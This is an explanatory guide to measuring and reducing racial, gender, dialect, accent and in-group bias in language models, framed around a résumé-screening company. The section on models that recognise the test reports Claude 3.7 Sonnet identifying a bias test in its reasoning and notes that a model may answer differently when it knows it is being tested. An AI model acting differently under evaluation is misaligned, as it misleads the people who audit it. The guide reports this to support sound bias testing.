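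The résumé company's 20,000 old applications are enough, but it should use a different application for each pair of names, because ten pairs on one application are not ten independent tests. A team that tests many models or groups also needs a stricter significance threshold. When Gao and colleagues divided the 5% threshold by 14, the number of models they tested, two of the nine gaps in favour of Black names were no longer significant.

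### Changing the dialect or the accent

People reveal their group through the way they write and speak as well as through their names. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models matched texts in African American English and Standard American English without stating the writer's race. The models associated the writers of African American English with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs, and in hypothetical trials convicted them and sentenced them to death more often. When the researchers asked about Black people directly, the models' answers were much more positive.

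The measure uses the probability that the model assigns to a word such as "reliable" as a description of the writer. If this is 1% after the African American English version and 2% after the Standard American version, the score for the pair is log(0.01 / 0.02), or −0.69. The researcher averages these scores over many pairs. A score below zero means that the word is less likely after the African American English version.

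A newer study by Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji won a best paper award at a conference on AI and ethics in October 2026. According to Smith (2026), in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, Abdullah and Orji gave ten open-weight (publicly downloadable) models the same sentences in Standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They then had the models judge the speaker as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, to see whether bias changes as the relationship becomes closer. Abdullah points out that this kind of bias lies in the probabilities a model assigns to words, so a team that reads only the model's final text may miss it.

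That makes the method sensitive, but a shift in probability does not always change a decision. For example, "reliable" could become half as likely and the model could still accept the tenant. A team also has to ask speakers of each dialect whether the versions have the same meaning and sound natural, to make sure that they differ only in dialect.

Models that accept speech can respond to accent even when the words are identical. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared the advice that three such models gave to speakers with different accents. When a language model judged the replies in pairs, those given to speakers with an Eastern European accent won only 31.6% of the time, the lowest rate of any accent. The difference was in helpfulness. On respectfulness, 88% of the comparisons ended in a tie, so a check for rudeness would have found almost nothing. But when the judge instead picked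 the best and worst of several replies, no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English, so the finding depends on the method of comparison.

The amount of accent bias also varies with the task. *VIBE* (2026) scored models on how much their answers differed between accents, and found the most bias when they gave advice (an average of 8.25) and the least when they reviewed job candidates (1.97). A company that uses a model for spoken interviews therefore cannot rely on a test of the same model in a customer helpline. The same pattern appeared in two collections of recordings, and models that ranked high for bias on one tended to rank high on the other (a correlation of 0.76). The second collection had only 24 speakers, which makes it harder to separate the effect of an accent from that of individual voices.

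### Results that change with the wording

Small changes to a test can alter or even reverse its result. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied the language of job postings. Models favoured candidates who were not White when a posting used inclusive language, but disadvantaged them when it used phrases about cultural fit. The résumé company should therefore test the model with its own job postings.

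*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management* (2026) describes an earlier study by Tonneau and colleagues that used 14.8 million prompts. Different cues for the same group changed the models' responses in ways that only partly overlapped, so the size and direction of the apparent bias depended on the cue. A first name can also suggest a person's class or age, and a model may respond to those instead of race.

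The same review describes an experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran on hiring, lending and medical triage, in which only the applicants' names differed. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. Having the model rank applicants rather than rate them made about as much difference as changing the applicants' group.

The same model can favour a group on one outcome and penalise it on another. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model was more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé and rated her as more qualified, but recommended lower pay for her.

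These findings mean that a test result applies only to the model, prompt, cue and outcome tested, but testing is still useful. A team can vary the wording, as Lee and Lai did with their 20 versions, and report the range of results. It should also test with the reasoning setting it will use in practice, because *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that this setting can change association scores considerably.

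### Models that recognise the test

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned "IAT" in its reasoning for about 16% of its answers, excluding refusals, while DeepSeek-R1 did so only seven times in total. The question of whether the task concerned bias came up in 88% of Claude's reasoning, compared with less than 4% for the other models whose reasoning Lee and Lai could read. A model may answer differently when it has identified a bias test than when it is sorting ordinary applications.

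Claude's recognition of the IAT does not fully explain its results. Claude mentioned the IAT nearly three times as often when the rule went against the stereotype, but in the race and gender tests it used fewer tokens under that rule. Lee and Lai do not determine the cause.

The problem could also affect name-swap tests. Gao and colleagues took the names for their test from the published lists of two well-known discrimination experiments, and Emily, Greg, Lakisha and Jamal appear in many texts about racial bias. A newer model might favour Lakisha partly because the name is associated with discrimination research. Nobody has shown that this happened, and there is no written reasoning to check because the researchers switched off reasoning in the models that allowed it. The résumé company can reduce the risk by using less famous names from its own applicants and leaving the rest of each application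 unchanged.

### Whether "implicit" is the right word

A person's bias is implicit when it affects a judgement without their intending it. No one has established that a language model intends or is aware of anything, so this definition cannot be applied directly to models.

Researchers use "implicit" for models in at least two ways. Bai and colleagues call a bias implicit if an indirect test reveals it, and they state that this usage implies nothing about a conscious or unconscious mind. They called their word test "LLM Implicit Bias" in the preprint and renamed it the "LLM Word Association Test" in the journal version, a name that describes the procedure better.

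Lee and Lai want the word "implicit" to describe how a model processes information. They object that word pairings are only outputs, and could reflect biases in the training data without resembling implicit thought in people. Their results concern efficiency, one of several features that psychologists associate with implicit bias, and they call the patterns "implicit bias-like". They accept that their test does not measure whether a process is unconscious, unintentional or hard to control. The test also gives models no time limit and measures how much they write while deliberating, whereas the human test requires people to respond quickly.

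The evidence supports the claim that a model can reject a stereotype when someone asks about it and still follow it in another task. In an earlier experiment that Lee and Lai describe, GPT-3.5 tended to complete sentences with stereotypes, such as women being nurses and men being surgeons, and then labelled its own sentences as wrong. Lin and Li go further and define implicit bias in models as "subtle, unconscious, and automatic", but none of the tests supports the word "unconscious".

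The word "implicit" is useful because it reminds people that a model can pass a test that uses direct questions and still be biased. But it also suggests that a hidden attitude produces the model's answers, which researchers have not shown. In a report on its screener, the company would do better to write that the model passed Group B's applications 2 percentage points less often when only the name differed. Readers can check that statement even if they disagree about whether models have attitudes.

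### Which test to use

The right test depends on what the team wants to know:

| Purpose | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Decide whether to use a model for screening | Name swaps on real applications, with the actual prompt and settings |
| Check a service for people who write or speak differently | The same request in each dialect or accent, comparing the decisions or advice |
| Find stereotypes that deserve a larger test | Word association and relative decision tests |
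| Examine associations in a collection of text | The embedding association test, on embeddings made from that text |
| Study how a model handles unfamiliar pairings | Reasoning-token counts, with refusals reported separately |

For the résumé company, the first test matters most. If the screener ranks applicants, the test should rank them too, because a model that gives two names the same result in separate yes-or-no decisions may still rank one above the other. The company should look for gaps in either direction and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model. It also needs its relabelled applications, because name swaps cannot reveal a poor proxy such as unpaid internships.

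## Testing a model for in-group and out-group bias

A name-swap test can show that a screener passes fewer applicants from Group B, but it cannot show in-group bias, which depends on the judge's group as well as the applicant's. A recruiter has a nationality and an old university. A language model has neither, so a team must first decide what would count as the model's in-group. There are at least four possibilities, and each needs its own test:

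| Possible in-group | Test |
|---|---|
| The group whose voice the model writes in | Compare what it writes after "We are" and "They are" |
| A persona in its instructions | Change the persona and keep the applicant the same |
| The majority in its training text | Compare how varied its descriptions of different groups are |
| Itself, or AI systems in general | Compare how it treats its own name or text with how it treats another model's |

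### Completing "We are" and "They are"

Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, tested 77 language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, in four steps:

1. Have the model write 1,000 sentences that begin "We are" and 1,000 that begin "They are", discarding very short or repetitive ones.
2. Use a separate classifier to mark each sentence as positive, neutral or negative.
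3. Divide the odds that a "We" sentence is positive by the odds that a "They" sentence is. The researchers call a ratio above 1 in-group solidarity.
4. Divide the odds that a "They" sentence is negative by the odds that a "We" sentence is. They call a ratio above 1 out-group hostility.

The calculation also adjusts for sentence length and variety of vocabulary. To compare the models with people, Hu and colleagues applied the same steps to human sentences from four large collections of web text, and then to sentences from real conversations between people and chatbots.

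| Source of the sentences | Solidarity ratio | Hostility ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 56 models given only the opening words | 1.93 | 2.15 |
| Human web text | 1.68 | 1.70 |
| Chatbots in real conversations | 1.80 | 1.57 |
| Users in real conversations | 1.86 | 2.58 |

The paper describes the first figure as "93% more likely", but the figure is a ratio of odds. If 30% of the "They" sentences are positive, a ratio of 1.93 means that about 45% of the "We" sentences are, which is about 50% more. Of the 56 models, 52 showed solidarity and 50 showed hostility. Most did not differ significantly from the human average. *Large language models act as if they are part of a group*, a commentary on the study, gives the likely reason, which is that models absorb prejudices from the human text they learn to predict.

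The terms "solidarity" and "hostility" imply more than the test measures. Both ratios compare "we" with "they", so a model whose "They" sentences were negative only 2% of the time would still count as hostile if its "We" sentences were negative 1% of the time. "They" also doesn't always refer to an out-group. On the web it can refer to a pair of shoes, and "We are" often opens a company's description of itself. Hu and colleagues found that adjusting for each sentence's topic changed the results little, but that does not establish what "they" refers to.

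Chatbots need a different prompt. According to the study's preprint, *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023), GPT-4 typically answered the bare words "We are" by saying that the message seemed to be cut off. When the researchers asked models to finish the sentence, they got many near-copies of "We are ready to tackle any challenge that comes our way." To avoid this, they put a random sentence from the web before the request. With this prompt, models trained to follow instructions mostly had ratios below 2, and several showed no significant bias. Some of that improvement may come from the prompt itself. A few models could handle both prompts. The new prompt lowered both ratios in one of them and raised both in another.

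### Changing the training text

Hu and colleagues also tested whether the training text causes the bias. They fine-tuned small models from the GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ families on tweets by American Republicans and Democrats. The solidarity ratio rose from 1.86 to 4.61 and the hostility ratio from 1.83 to 6.50. If 20% of a model's "We" sentences are negative, the increase in the hostility ratio means that 62% of its "They" sentences are negative, up from 31%.

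They then repeated the training on filtered tweets, using the smallest GPT-2 model. Removing half of the positive sentences about "us", or half of the negative sentences about "them", made little difference. Removing all of either kind reduced the bias further. When they removed all of both kinds, the bias fell to about the level of the original model or below it, and solidarity almost disappeared.

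This is better evidence of cause than the audit of LAION-400M, which did not retrain any models. However, the filter removed the kind of sentence that the test counts, so a model trained on the remaining tweets would score well even if it still treated people unequally in other tasks. The model was also very small by current standards, with 124 million parameters. Hu and colleagues add that such filtering could remove people's authentic views from the data.

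### Chinese models and 240 social groups

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the test to ten Chinese models in *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns*. Nearly all wrote more positively about "us" and more negatively about "them", but many of the odds ratios were between 1.0 and 1.2. An odds ratio of 1.2 means that if 30% of one set of sentences is positive, 34% of the other set is. Hostility toward "them" was stronger in base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions.

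Liu and colleagues also scored each sentence with Perspective, the toxicity detector that Sap and colleagues examined. Sentences about "them" scored higher in nearly all the models, typically by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. These small gaps often persisted in instruction-trained models whose positive and negative sentences were fairly balanced. Written Mandarin has a default word for "they" and another for a group of women. In several models, the feminine word led to more toxic sentences than the default.

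The most useful addition to a test prompt is the name of the group. For example, "As Shanghainese, we often" and "As Shanghainese, they often" describe the same people, but only the first makes the speaker a member of the group. Liu and colleagues wrote such prompts for 240 groups in 13 categories. Their results for positive and negative sentences come from one base model, Qwen3-8B-Base. Its odds ratios were typically above 1.4 for gender, race and nationality, but close to or below 1 for Chinese ethnic groups and levels of education. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that education is among the categories with the most bias.

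### Giving the model an identity

Many applications begin with an instruction such as "You are an experienced recruiter", and a persona can bring group memberships with it. Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025), in *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*, gave four models personas that differed in race, nationality or religion. The models read 6,050 short accounts of real experiences, such as receiving dozens of job rejections, and predicted from 0 to 100 how strongly the person had felt a given emotion. The researchers varied the group of the person in the account as well as the persona's. The gap score is:

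gap = (average for same-group pairs − average for different-group pairs) / standard deviation of the averages for all pairs

| Model | Race or ethnicity | Nationality | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.73 | 2.40 | 1.97 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 1.16 | 1.09 | 1.26 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.66 | 0.33 | −0.19 |

A positive score means that the model predicted stronger feelings when the persona and the person belonged to the same group. For race in Llama-3.1-8B, the standard deviation was 15.4 points, so the gap was about 27 points out of 100. When the researchers named the emotion in the account and rewrote the account in the third person, the score barely changed (1.62), but the standard deviation fell to 7.8 points and the gap to 13. A team should therefore report the gap in points as well as the score.

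The largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, had the smallest gap on average. Its score for religion, −0.19, is within the range expected by chance. With stricter instructions to stay in character, the score fell to −1.20, outside that range, and the persona then predicted stronger feelings for people of other religions.

These models may be giving the answers they predict a member of the group would give. In Llama-3.1-8B, the stricter instructions widened the nationality gap from 2.40 to 3.78. The lowest prediction for any pair of nationalities came from a Palestinian persona judging an Israeli's feelings, which suggests that the model was drawing on text about the conflict in its training data. The study is therefore better evidence about the effect of personas than about how a model behaves without one. Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *Persona Setting Pitfall*, likewise found that assigned identities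 produced bias against the out-group as strong as the favouritism towards the in-group.

A persona can also affect which facts a model accepts. In Lei, Wang and colleagues' *Truth or Tribe* (2026), a model playing one character answered a multiple-choice question, saw the answers of two other characters, one similar to its own character and one different, and then chose again. The table shows how often the models' final answers were correct on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, when the two characters differed most in their similarity to the model's own.

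| Who gave the right answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither character | 52.8% | 61.5% | 28.1% |
| The different character | 58.0% | 60.2% | 49.8% |
| The similar character | 87.0% | 86.1% | 86.1% |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave little or no weight to a right answer from the character who was less like the model's own. When the two characters were almost equally similar to the model's own, it made little difference which of them was right. Hiding the characters' descriptions nearly removed the preference for the more similar character.

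Much of the increase in errors occurred regardless of whether the wrong answer came from a similar or different source. Showing GPT-4o a single wrong answer raised its error rate by 20.1 percentage points if the source was similar and by 14.2 if it was different. For Qwen3-8B, the increases were 44.0 and 41.4 points.

It is also unclear whether the preference is based on group membership. In Lei and colleagues' printed example, the model plays a software engineer, the similar character is an analytical data scientist, and the dissimilar one is an artist who prefers intuition to technical analysis. Trusting the data scientist on a technical question could be a reasonable judgement of expertise. The study drew its characters from a varied collection, so differences in expertise may partly cancel out. A stricter test would match the two characters for expertise and vary only their religion or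 home town.

The résumé company can test a persona the way it would test annotators, by crossing the persona's group with the applicant's. Suppose it gives the screener the persona of a graduate of one of two universities, and everything else in the applications is the same:

| Persona | North graduates passed | South graduates passed |
|---|---|---|
| North graduate | 46% | 40% |
| South graduate | 42% | 43% |

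The in-group effect is (46 − 42) − (40 − 43), or 7 percentage points.

### Whether stories about a group are all alike

Out-group homogeneity bias concerns variety, so a test for it must compare many descriptions of the same group. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, had GPT-3.5 write 30-word texts about men and women from four American racial and ethnic groups. The texts took 13 forms, such as stories and biographies, with 500 of each form for each of the eight groups. They then converted each text into an embedding and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair, which means 124,750 pairs for 500 texts.

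Pairs of texts about African Americans were more alike than pairs about White Americans by 0.33 standard deviations, so a random pair about African Americans would be more alike than a random pair about White Americans roughly 60% of the time. The difference was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. Texts about women were more alike than texts about men by only 0.037 standard deviations. The study reports extremely narrow margins of error, but it treats the pairs as independent even though each text appears in 499 of them. The results, particularly the one for gender, are therefore less certain than those margins suggest.

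This test has no explicit in-group. Lee and colleagues call the pattern "homogeneity bias" and attribute it to status, rather than to the model describing minorities as an outsider from the majority would. They cite research in which members of low-status groups also saw their own group as less varied than the dominant one.

In *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, Lee and Jeon (2025) repeated the test on six newer models with 200 different prompts. Stories about Black people were more alike than stories about White people in five of the six models, and stories about women were more alike than stories about men in five. One model reversed the race result and another reversed the gender result. In all three GPT models, stories about White women were more alike than stories about Black men, so gender mattered more than race, unlike in the 2024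 study. The direction of the bias is fairly consistent across models, but its size depends on the model, the prompts and probably the software that measures similarity.

A model might write similar stories about a group because its probability for each next word is concentrated on fewer options. Lee and Jeon tested this by calculating the entropy of the model's 20 most likely next tokens, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each token's probability. Entropy is 0 when one token is certain and 1 when two are equally likely. Entropy did not differ between men and women in any model, and the few differences by race went in both directions. This helps to explain why raising the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random, did not remove the bias in an earlier study.

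A similarity score combines topic, vocabulary and style in one number, so a team needs to read the texts to learn whether the problem is the topic, a few repeated adjectives or the characters themselves. Two of the stories about African American men in the 2024 study both begin "In a world divided by prejudice". If a model treats the race in a prompt as the subject of the story, the stories will resemble one another even if the characters have different jobs and personalities. This is still stereotyping, because it reduces a group to one topic. Lin and Li describe a study in which GPT-4's stories about Chinese people mentioned kung fu and its descriptions of Latina women often used the word "vibrant".

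The scores also need a baseline. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, found that stories by ten models were consistently more alike than human stories written from the same prompts. High similarity within one group is therefore weak evidence of bias unless it is higher than for other groups. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) used a baseline of 0.09, the average similarity of 2,000 random stories from all the models. In most models, stories built on female stereotypes were slightly more alike than those built on male ones, but no model's average passed 0.27, the level the study treated as abnormally high.

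Survey answers avoid the problem of vocabulary and allow a comparison with real people. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) compared models' simulated answers about abortion with those in a national American survey. In 40% of the real survey's demographic subgroups, more than 95% of members gave the same answer. The share of such subgroups was 80% in the answers from GPT-4 and the largest Llama model. This shows that models make groups in general look too uniform. A team would have to compare the error for each group to find out whether models do this more to Group B.

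If the résumé company uses a model to summarise applications, it can remove differences in topic from the test by having the model summarise the same 200 applications twice, once with names that suggest Group A and once with names that suggest Group B. The careers are identical in both sets, so if the Group B summaries resemble one another more than the Group A summaries do, the names are the cause.

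### Models that favour themselves

A model's in-group could also be the model itself. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models the word-pairing task that Bai and colleagues used, but replaced the social groups with the names of AI models. When used through its public website, GPT-4o paired "GPT" with good words and "Gemini" with bad ones 98% of the time. Gemini and Claude also favoured their own names.

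The preference disappeared when the researchers used GPT-4o through the API. The API version had no instruction stating which model it was, so the researchers could give it a true or false identity. The table shows how often GPT-4o's pairings favoured the name "GPT".

| Identity in the instructions | GPT over Gemini | GPT over Claude |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 51% |
| ChatGPT | 94% | 91% |
| The competitor | 0.2% | 0.4% |

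GPT-4o had the same training in every row, so familiarity with its own name cannot explain this. The effect also appeared with "Kingo", an invented model that no training text could have praised. The instruction "You are not ChatGPT" did not produce a preference for GPT, so mentioning the name was not enough. The preference also does not seem to be simple role-play, at least in Gemini, whose bias did not change when the researchers also told it to be neutral.

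The preference therefore follows the identity in the instructions. It is less clear that this is in-group bias, because preferring oneself is not the same as preferring one's group. The models also favoured the companies that made them, and those companies' chief executives, over rival companies and executives, which is closer to group bias. As in Bai and colleagues' tests, a score near 100% does not mean that the preference is strong. But Lehr and colleagues report that self-preference also affected evaluations of job candidates who had some connection with the model.

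Familiarity better explains a different finding, that models rate their own writing and judgements above those of other models. Lehr and colleagues review several possible reasons. The model's own text may be better, although some of the preference remains after researchers account for quality. The text may also be more familiar to the model, or the model may favour a certain style both when it writes and when it rates. The preference can extend to other models in the same family, which looks like in-group bias but could equally come from a shared style.

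This matters to the résumé company because some applicants will use a chatbot to polish their applications. If the screener prefers text from its own family of models, it will favour applicants who use that software and disadvantage any group whose members use it less. To check, the company can have several models rewrite the same applications without changing any facts, and compare the pass rates. It can then label each application with the model that wrote it, naming the wrong model on half of them. If the screener prefers applications labelled as its own family's, whichever model wrote them, the preference depends on identity, as in the word-pairing experiments. If it prefers its own family's text regardless of the label, familiarity or style is the more likely cause, and hiding the name of the model will not help.

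## Reducing the bias in a model and in its use

If a name-swap test shows that the screener passes Group B less often, the company's options depend on how much of the model it controls. A company that trains its own model can change the training text, and one that runs an open-weight model can also edit its internal calculations. A company that rents a model from a supplier can change only the input and how its staff use the output.

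### Swapping group terms in the training text

Counterfactual data augmentation adds training text, whereas the methods in earlier sections reweight labels or filter fine-tuning data. *It's All in the Name* (2019) describes the simplest version, which Lu and colleagues proposed in 2018 with a list of 124 pairs of gendered words. Software turns "the woman cleaned the kitchen" into "the man cleaned the kitchen", and the model learns from both sentences.

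Suppose a recruiter gave a man's application 7 points and an equally good woman's application 6. The company copies each application, swaps the gendered words in the copy and keeps the score. The men's and women's versions now both average 6.5, so the swapped words don't help the model predict the score. But if the woman also mentioned netball, both versions of her application mention it and both have the lower score, so the model can still learn to give lower scores to applications that mention netball.

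Swapping gendered words can also produce bad text. "Her" sometimes has to become "his" and sometimes "him", and a passage about Queen Elizabeth should not call her a king. Lu and colleagues' improved version uses grammar to handle both cases. Other errors are harder to prevent with a word list, such as the example in *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) of a sentence about a man who has hot flashes because of menopause. The same paper adds that the extra text slows training. Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, also criticise word lists for producing ungrammatical sentences and missing any term not on the list.

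The method does reduce some biases. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* reports that it narrowed a gap in coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. Models had done better when the answer fitted a gender stereotype.

Training on swapped text often makes a model worse at language in general, because the new sentences differ from ordinary writing. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, tried to prevent this in four steps:

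1. Swap the gendered words in each sentence.
2. Have a larger language model rewrite the result with more context, so that it reads naturally.
3. Measure how uncertain the smaller model is about the meaning of each new sentence, and discard the most uncertain ones (for example, the top 30%).
4. Fine-tune the smaller model on the rest.

They tested five small models, including BERT, GPT-2 and a Llama model with a billion parameters, and report that bias fell without a loss of language ability. Their main bias scores measure how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to its opposite, with 50% as the ideal. A model could reach 50% by favouring stereotypes on some topics and opposing them on others, so a team should check each topic separately. The larger model may also add stereotypes when it rewrites a sentence, so someone should read a sample of the rewrites.

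### Removing a direction from word embeddings

In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed removing gender from word embeddings after training. They subtracted the list of numbers for "he" from the list for "she", and did the same with similar pairs. The differences all point in roughly the same direction. If *g* is that direction, scaled to length 1, then the edited version of a word *w* is:

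*w*′ = *w* − (*w* · *g*) *g*

The product *w* · *g* measures how far a word's vector *w* leans towards one gender, where *g* is the gender direction. If *g* is (1, 0) and "engineer" is (−0.3, 0.8), the lean is −0.3, and removing it gives (0, 0.8). The researchers did not edit words such as "grandmother", because their meaning includes gender. Crowd workers judged 19% of the embeddings' analogies to be stereotyped before the edit and 6% after it.

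In 2019 Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed that much of the gender information remained after the edit. They took the words that had originally leaned most strongly towards men or women and had software sort the edited versions into two clusters, without giving it gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original leanings more than 90% of the time. "Nurse" and "receptionist" no longer lean along *g*, but their other numbers are still similar, so a model can still treat them as the same kind of word. A test that measures bias only along *g* would miss this, because the edit removes exactly what the test measures.

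### Instructions and internal edits in a hiring test

Language models are harder to edit than word embeddings because they calculate new lists of numbers, called activations, for every token at every layer. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) compared editing these activations with the simpler option of telling the model not to discriminate.

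One study used 111 real résumés from information technology, changed the names, and compared how often models recommended an interview. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, which ranged from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles. With a simple prompt, the instructions seemed to work, and the gap in recommendation rates was under 2 percentage points in all four open-weight models.

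Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. With Meta's description in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps always favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Meta's description includes welcoming phrases such as "from all backgrounds", but removing them all made little difference, so the cause is unclear.

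The internal edit works like this for race, and in the same way for gender:

1. Run the model on texts about White people and texts about Black people, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This is the direction *u*.
3. Find *b*, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along *u*.
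4. During screening, move every activation *v* to the midpoint: *v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) *u*

If the White average is at 4 along *u* and the Black average is at 2, the edit moves everyone to 3. Bolukbasi's formula would move everyone to 0, which may be far from any value the model normally produces. When Karvonen and Marks tried that formula, it severely damaged the Gemma-3 models.

With the midpoint edit, the gaps were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5, even though the researchers had found the directions using invented scenarios rather than résumés. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points in Mistral Small and 0.5 in Gemma-2, but by 1.1 and 3.7 in two versions of Gemma-3.

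This is better evidence than the early work on embeddings had, because Karvonen and Marks measured decisions rather than the direction they had removed. Some trace of race probably remains in the activations, and it might affect decisions under a prompt they did not test. Their prompts mostly lacked the detailed job descriptions that a real screener would have. The edit covers only the groups it was built for, so it would not remove a penalty for disability. It also does nothing about a poor proxy such as unpaid internships. A company that rents its model cannot make the edit unless the supplier offers it.

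### Preference training

Developers use preference training to make chatbots helpful and to discourage open prejudice, but it can also add bias. Raters compare two replies and choose the better one. A separate reward model learns to give higher scores to the kind of reply that raters choose, and developers then train the chatbot to write replies that score highly.

Training a chatbot with a reward model can turn a mild preference among raters into a nearly uniform pattern in the chatbot's replies. Developers commonly train reward models on the assumption that the chance of a rater preferring reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*A − *r*B)), where *r*A and *r*B are the scores the model gives the two replies. Suppose two replies are equally helpful, but raters choose the one in mainstream American English over the one in African American English 60% of the time. The reward model learns to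 score the mainstream reply higher by log(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41. A chatbot trained to maximise this score would then write in mainstream English nearly every time, unless the developers limit how far training can change it.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. The study used software to translate the prompts and replies into African American English, then checked whether the models still scored the better reply higher. All 17 became less accurate, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was significant in 12. In one example, the prompt was a request for the PIN of a partner's phone. One model scored the refusal higher in mainstream English, but scored the reply that gave a PIN higher in African American English.

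The reward models also scored replies in mainstream English higher even when the prompt was in African American English, so they would train a chatbot to answer the dialect's speakers in mainstream English. Those speakers may not object to this. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which the dialect's speakers rated a chatbot that used African American English as less desirable than one that used standard English.

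The translations may exaggerate the bias. Speakers of the dialect rated the naturalness of one set of the translation rules at only 3 out of 5, and a reward model may give odd spelling a lower score whatever the dialect. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six models scored mainstream English significantly higher and nine scored African American English higher, though some differences were tiny. These texts are also an imperfect test because they had no prompts and came mostly from social media.

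Mire and colleagues suggest that the drop in accuracy comes partly from a shortage of African American English in the data that raters judged, and their study does not show that the raters were prejudiced. Collecting judgements from speakers of the dialect might help, but the researchers did not test this, and they warn that more data would not remove biases that a model learned earlier in training.

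### Hiding the group or averaging over it

A company that cannot change a model can still change the model's input, starting by removing names. But models can work out a person's group from very little information. Lin and Li describe a study in which models inferred sensitive attributes from usernames and email addresses and made discriminatory recommendations as a result.

Karvonen and Marks tested whether models infer race from an applicant's college. They removed the identifying details from résumés and added a line saying that the applicant belonged to the alumni network of either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, where most students are not Black. When given Meta's description, the models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges. The internal edit, which the researchers had built from other signs of race, greatly reduced this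 gap. Although the colleges differ in more than race, this result suggests that the models were using the college as a proxy for race.

The company could also hide colleges, but then it would lose information about applicants' education. Dialect is harder to hide because it appears throughout an applicant's writing, and rewriting a cover letter in standard English could change its meaning.

Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, use one model to rewrite each application a company receives, once for each group, changing only the signs of group membership. The company's screening model then scores all the versions, and the company uses the average. If an application gets a 70% chance of success as a man's and 60% as a woman's, its final score is 65% whoever sent it.

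Matton and colleagues prove that simple averaging ranks people in the same order as the best possible predictor that ignores the group. The proof assumes that changing the group shifts the log odds by the same amount for everyone. The averaged probabilities can still be too high or too low, so the company should choose its cut-off again after it starts averaging. In tests with six language models on two sets of texts, a procedure that chose between simple and weighted averages did better than other methods that leave the model unchanged. The procedure often performed nearly as well as models fine-tuned on data in which group and label were unrelated.

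Averaging fails if the rewriting is incomplete. A version with a man's name and a women's college still suggests that the applicant is a woman. Averaging also requires at least two scores and a rewrite for every application, which makes screening slower and more expensive.

### Switching reasoning on

In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Molly Apsel and Michael Jones tested whether switching on reasoning reduces a model's bias. They gave four families of models the word association test on 15 stereotypes, 50 times each, with and without reasoning. The table shows the average scores, where 0 means no pattern.

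| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning cut the scores by more than two thirds for GPT and Claude, but made no significant difference for Gemini or Llama. The GPT result is less reliable than the Claude one because it compares GPT-4.1 with a different model, o3, whereas Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have a setting that turns reasoning on. The researchers asked Llama to think step by step.

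The effect also depended on the stereotype. It was largest for race and guilt, and close to zero for skin tone and body weight. Apsel and Jones point out that words such as "dark" and "thin" have many meanings that do not concern people, so a model may not treat the task as one about prejudice. Reasoning had no effect on associations without a social meaning, such as the link between "restore" and pleasant words, so it does not weaken associations in general. It may draw on what the model learned in training about avoiding prejudice.

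Lee and Lai found that o3-mini used more reasoning tokens when a rule went against a stereotype, which fits this explanation. A model can give a balanced answer and still use extra reasoning to reach it. But the two studies used different models and tasks, so they do not show that the extra reasoning removes the bias.

Lower association scores also do not guarantee fairer hiring. In Karvonen and Marks's test, asking the models for reasoning removed the racial gap that Meta's description had caused, but the gap returned when the prompt included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

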